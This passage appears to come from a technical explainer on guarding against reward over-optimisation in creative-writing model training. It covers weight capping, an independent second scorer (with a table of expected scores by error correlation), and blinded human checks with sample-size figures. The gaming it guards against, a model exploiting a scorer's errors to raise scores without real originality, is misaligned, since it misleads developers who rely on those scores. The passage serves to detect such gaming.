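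Capping the weights limits the influence of outliers. In the last row of the table of effective shares, a cap of 0.1 would raise the effective share from 23% to 48%. It would also greatly reduce the influence of a garbled text with an extreme score. However, a cap limits brilliant texts as well as garbled ones, and it leaves smaller errors in place. Nguyen and colleagues used a cap to stabilise importance weights, which supports capping in general but doesn't test it on creativity scores.

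A second scorer that has no role in training can reveal errors in the first, provided its own errors are different. Take the equal-variance example and add a second score that is just as noisy. Texts that score 2 above average on the first score have an expected originality of 1. Their expected second score depends on the correlation between the two errors:

| Correlation between the errors | Expected second score | True originality |
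|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

A second scorer can reveal over-optimisation only to the extent that its errors are independent of the training scorer's. Two embedding models trained on similar text may make many of the same errors, so a different kind of measure, such as a classifier of distinct ideas, is more useful. CrPO's main test reused the training formulas, and NoveltyBench provided this different kind of measure. If a developer repeatedly uses the second scorer to choose settings and checkpoints, its errors also begin to influence the model, and the final test needs a third measure.

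Human checks are the most direct safeguard because they don't depend on a formula for originality. Even the over-optimisation curves rely on automatic judges, GPT-4 in the 2024 summarisation study and a reward model in the work of Shi and colleagues. But small human tests miss moderate changes. A developer needs about 200 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 60% to 40% at the 5% significance level, and the CrPO study had 16 for each pair of models.

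The judges should read complete, randomly chosen outputs without knowing which model wrote them, and should rate originality, quality and relevance separately. Lower quality at a late checkpoint than at an early one would suggest overtraining. If the training score has risen at every checkpoint but the originality ratings have not risen even at the early ones, the problem is more likely to be the score.
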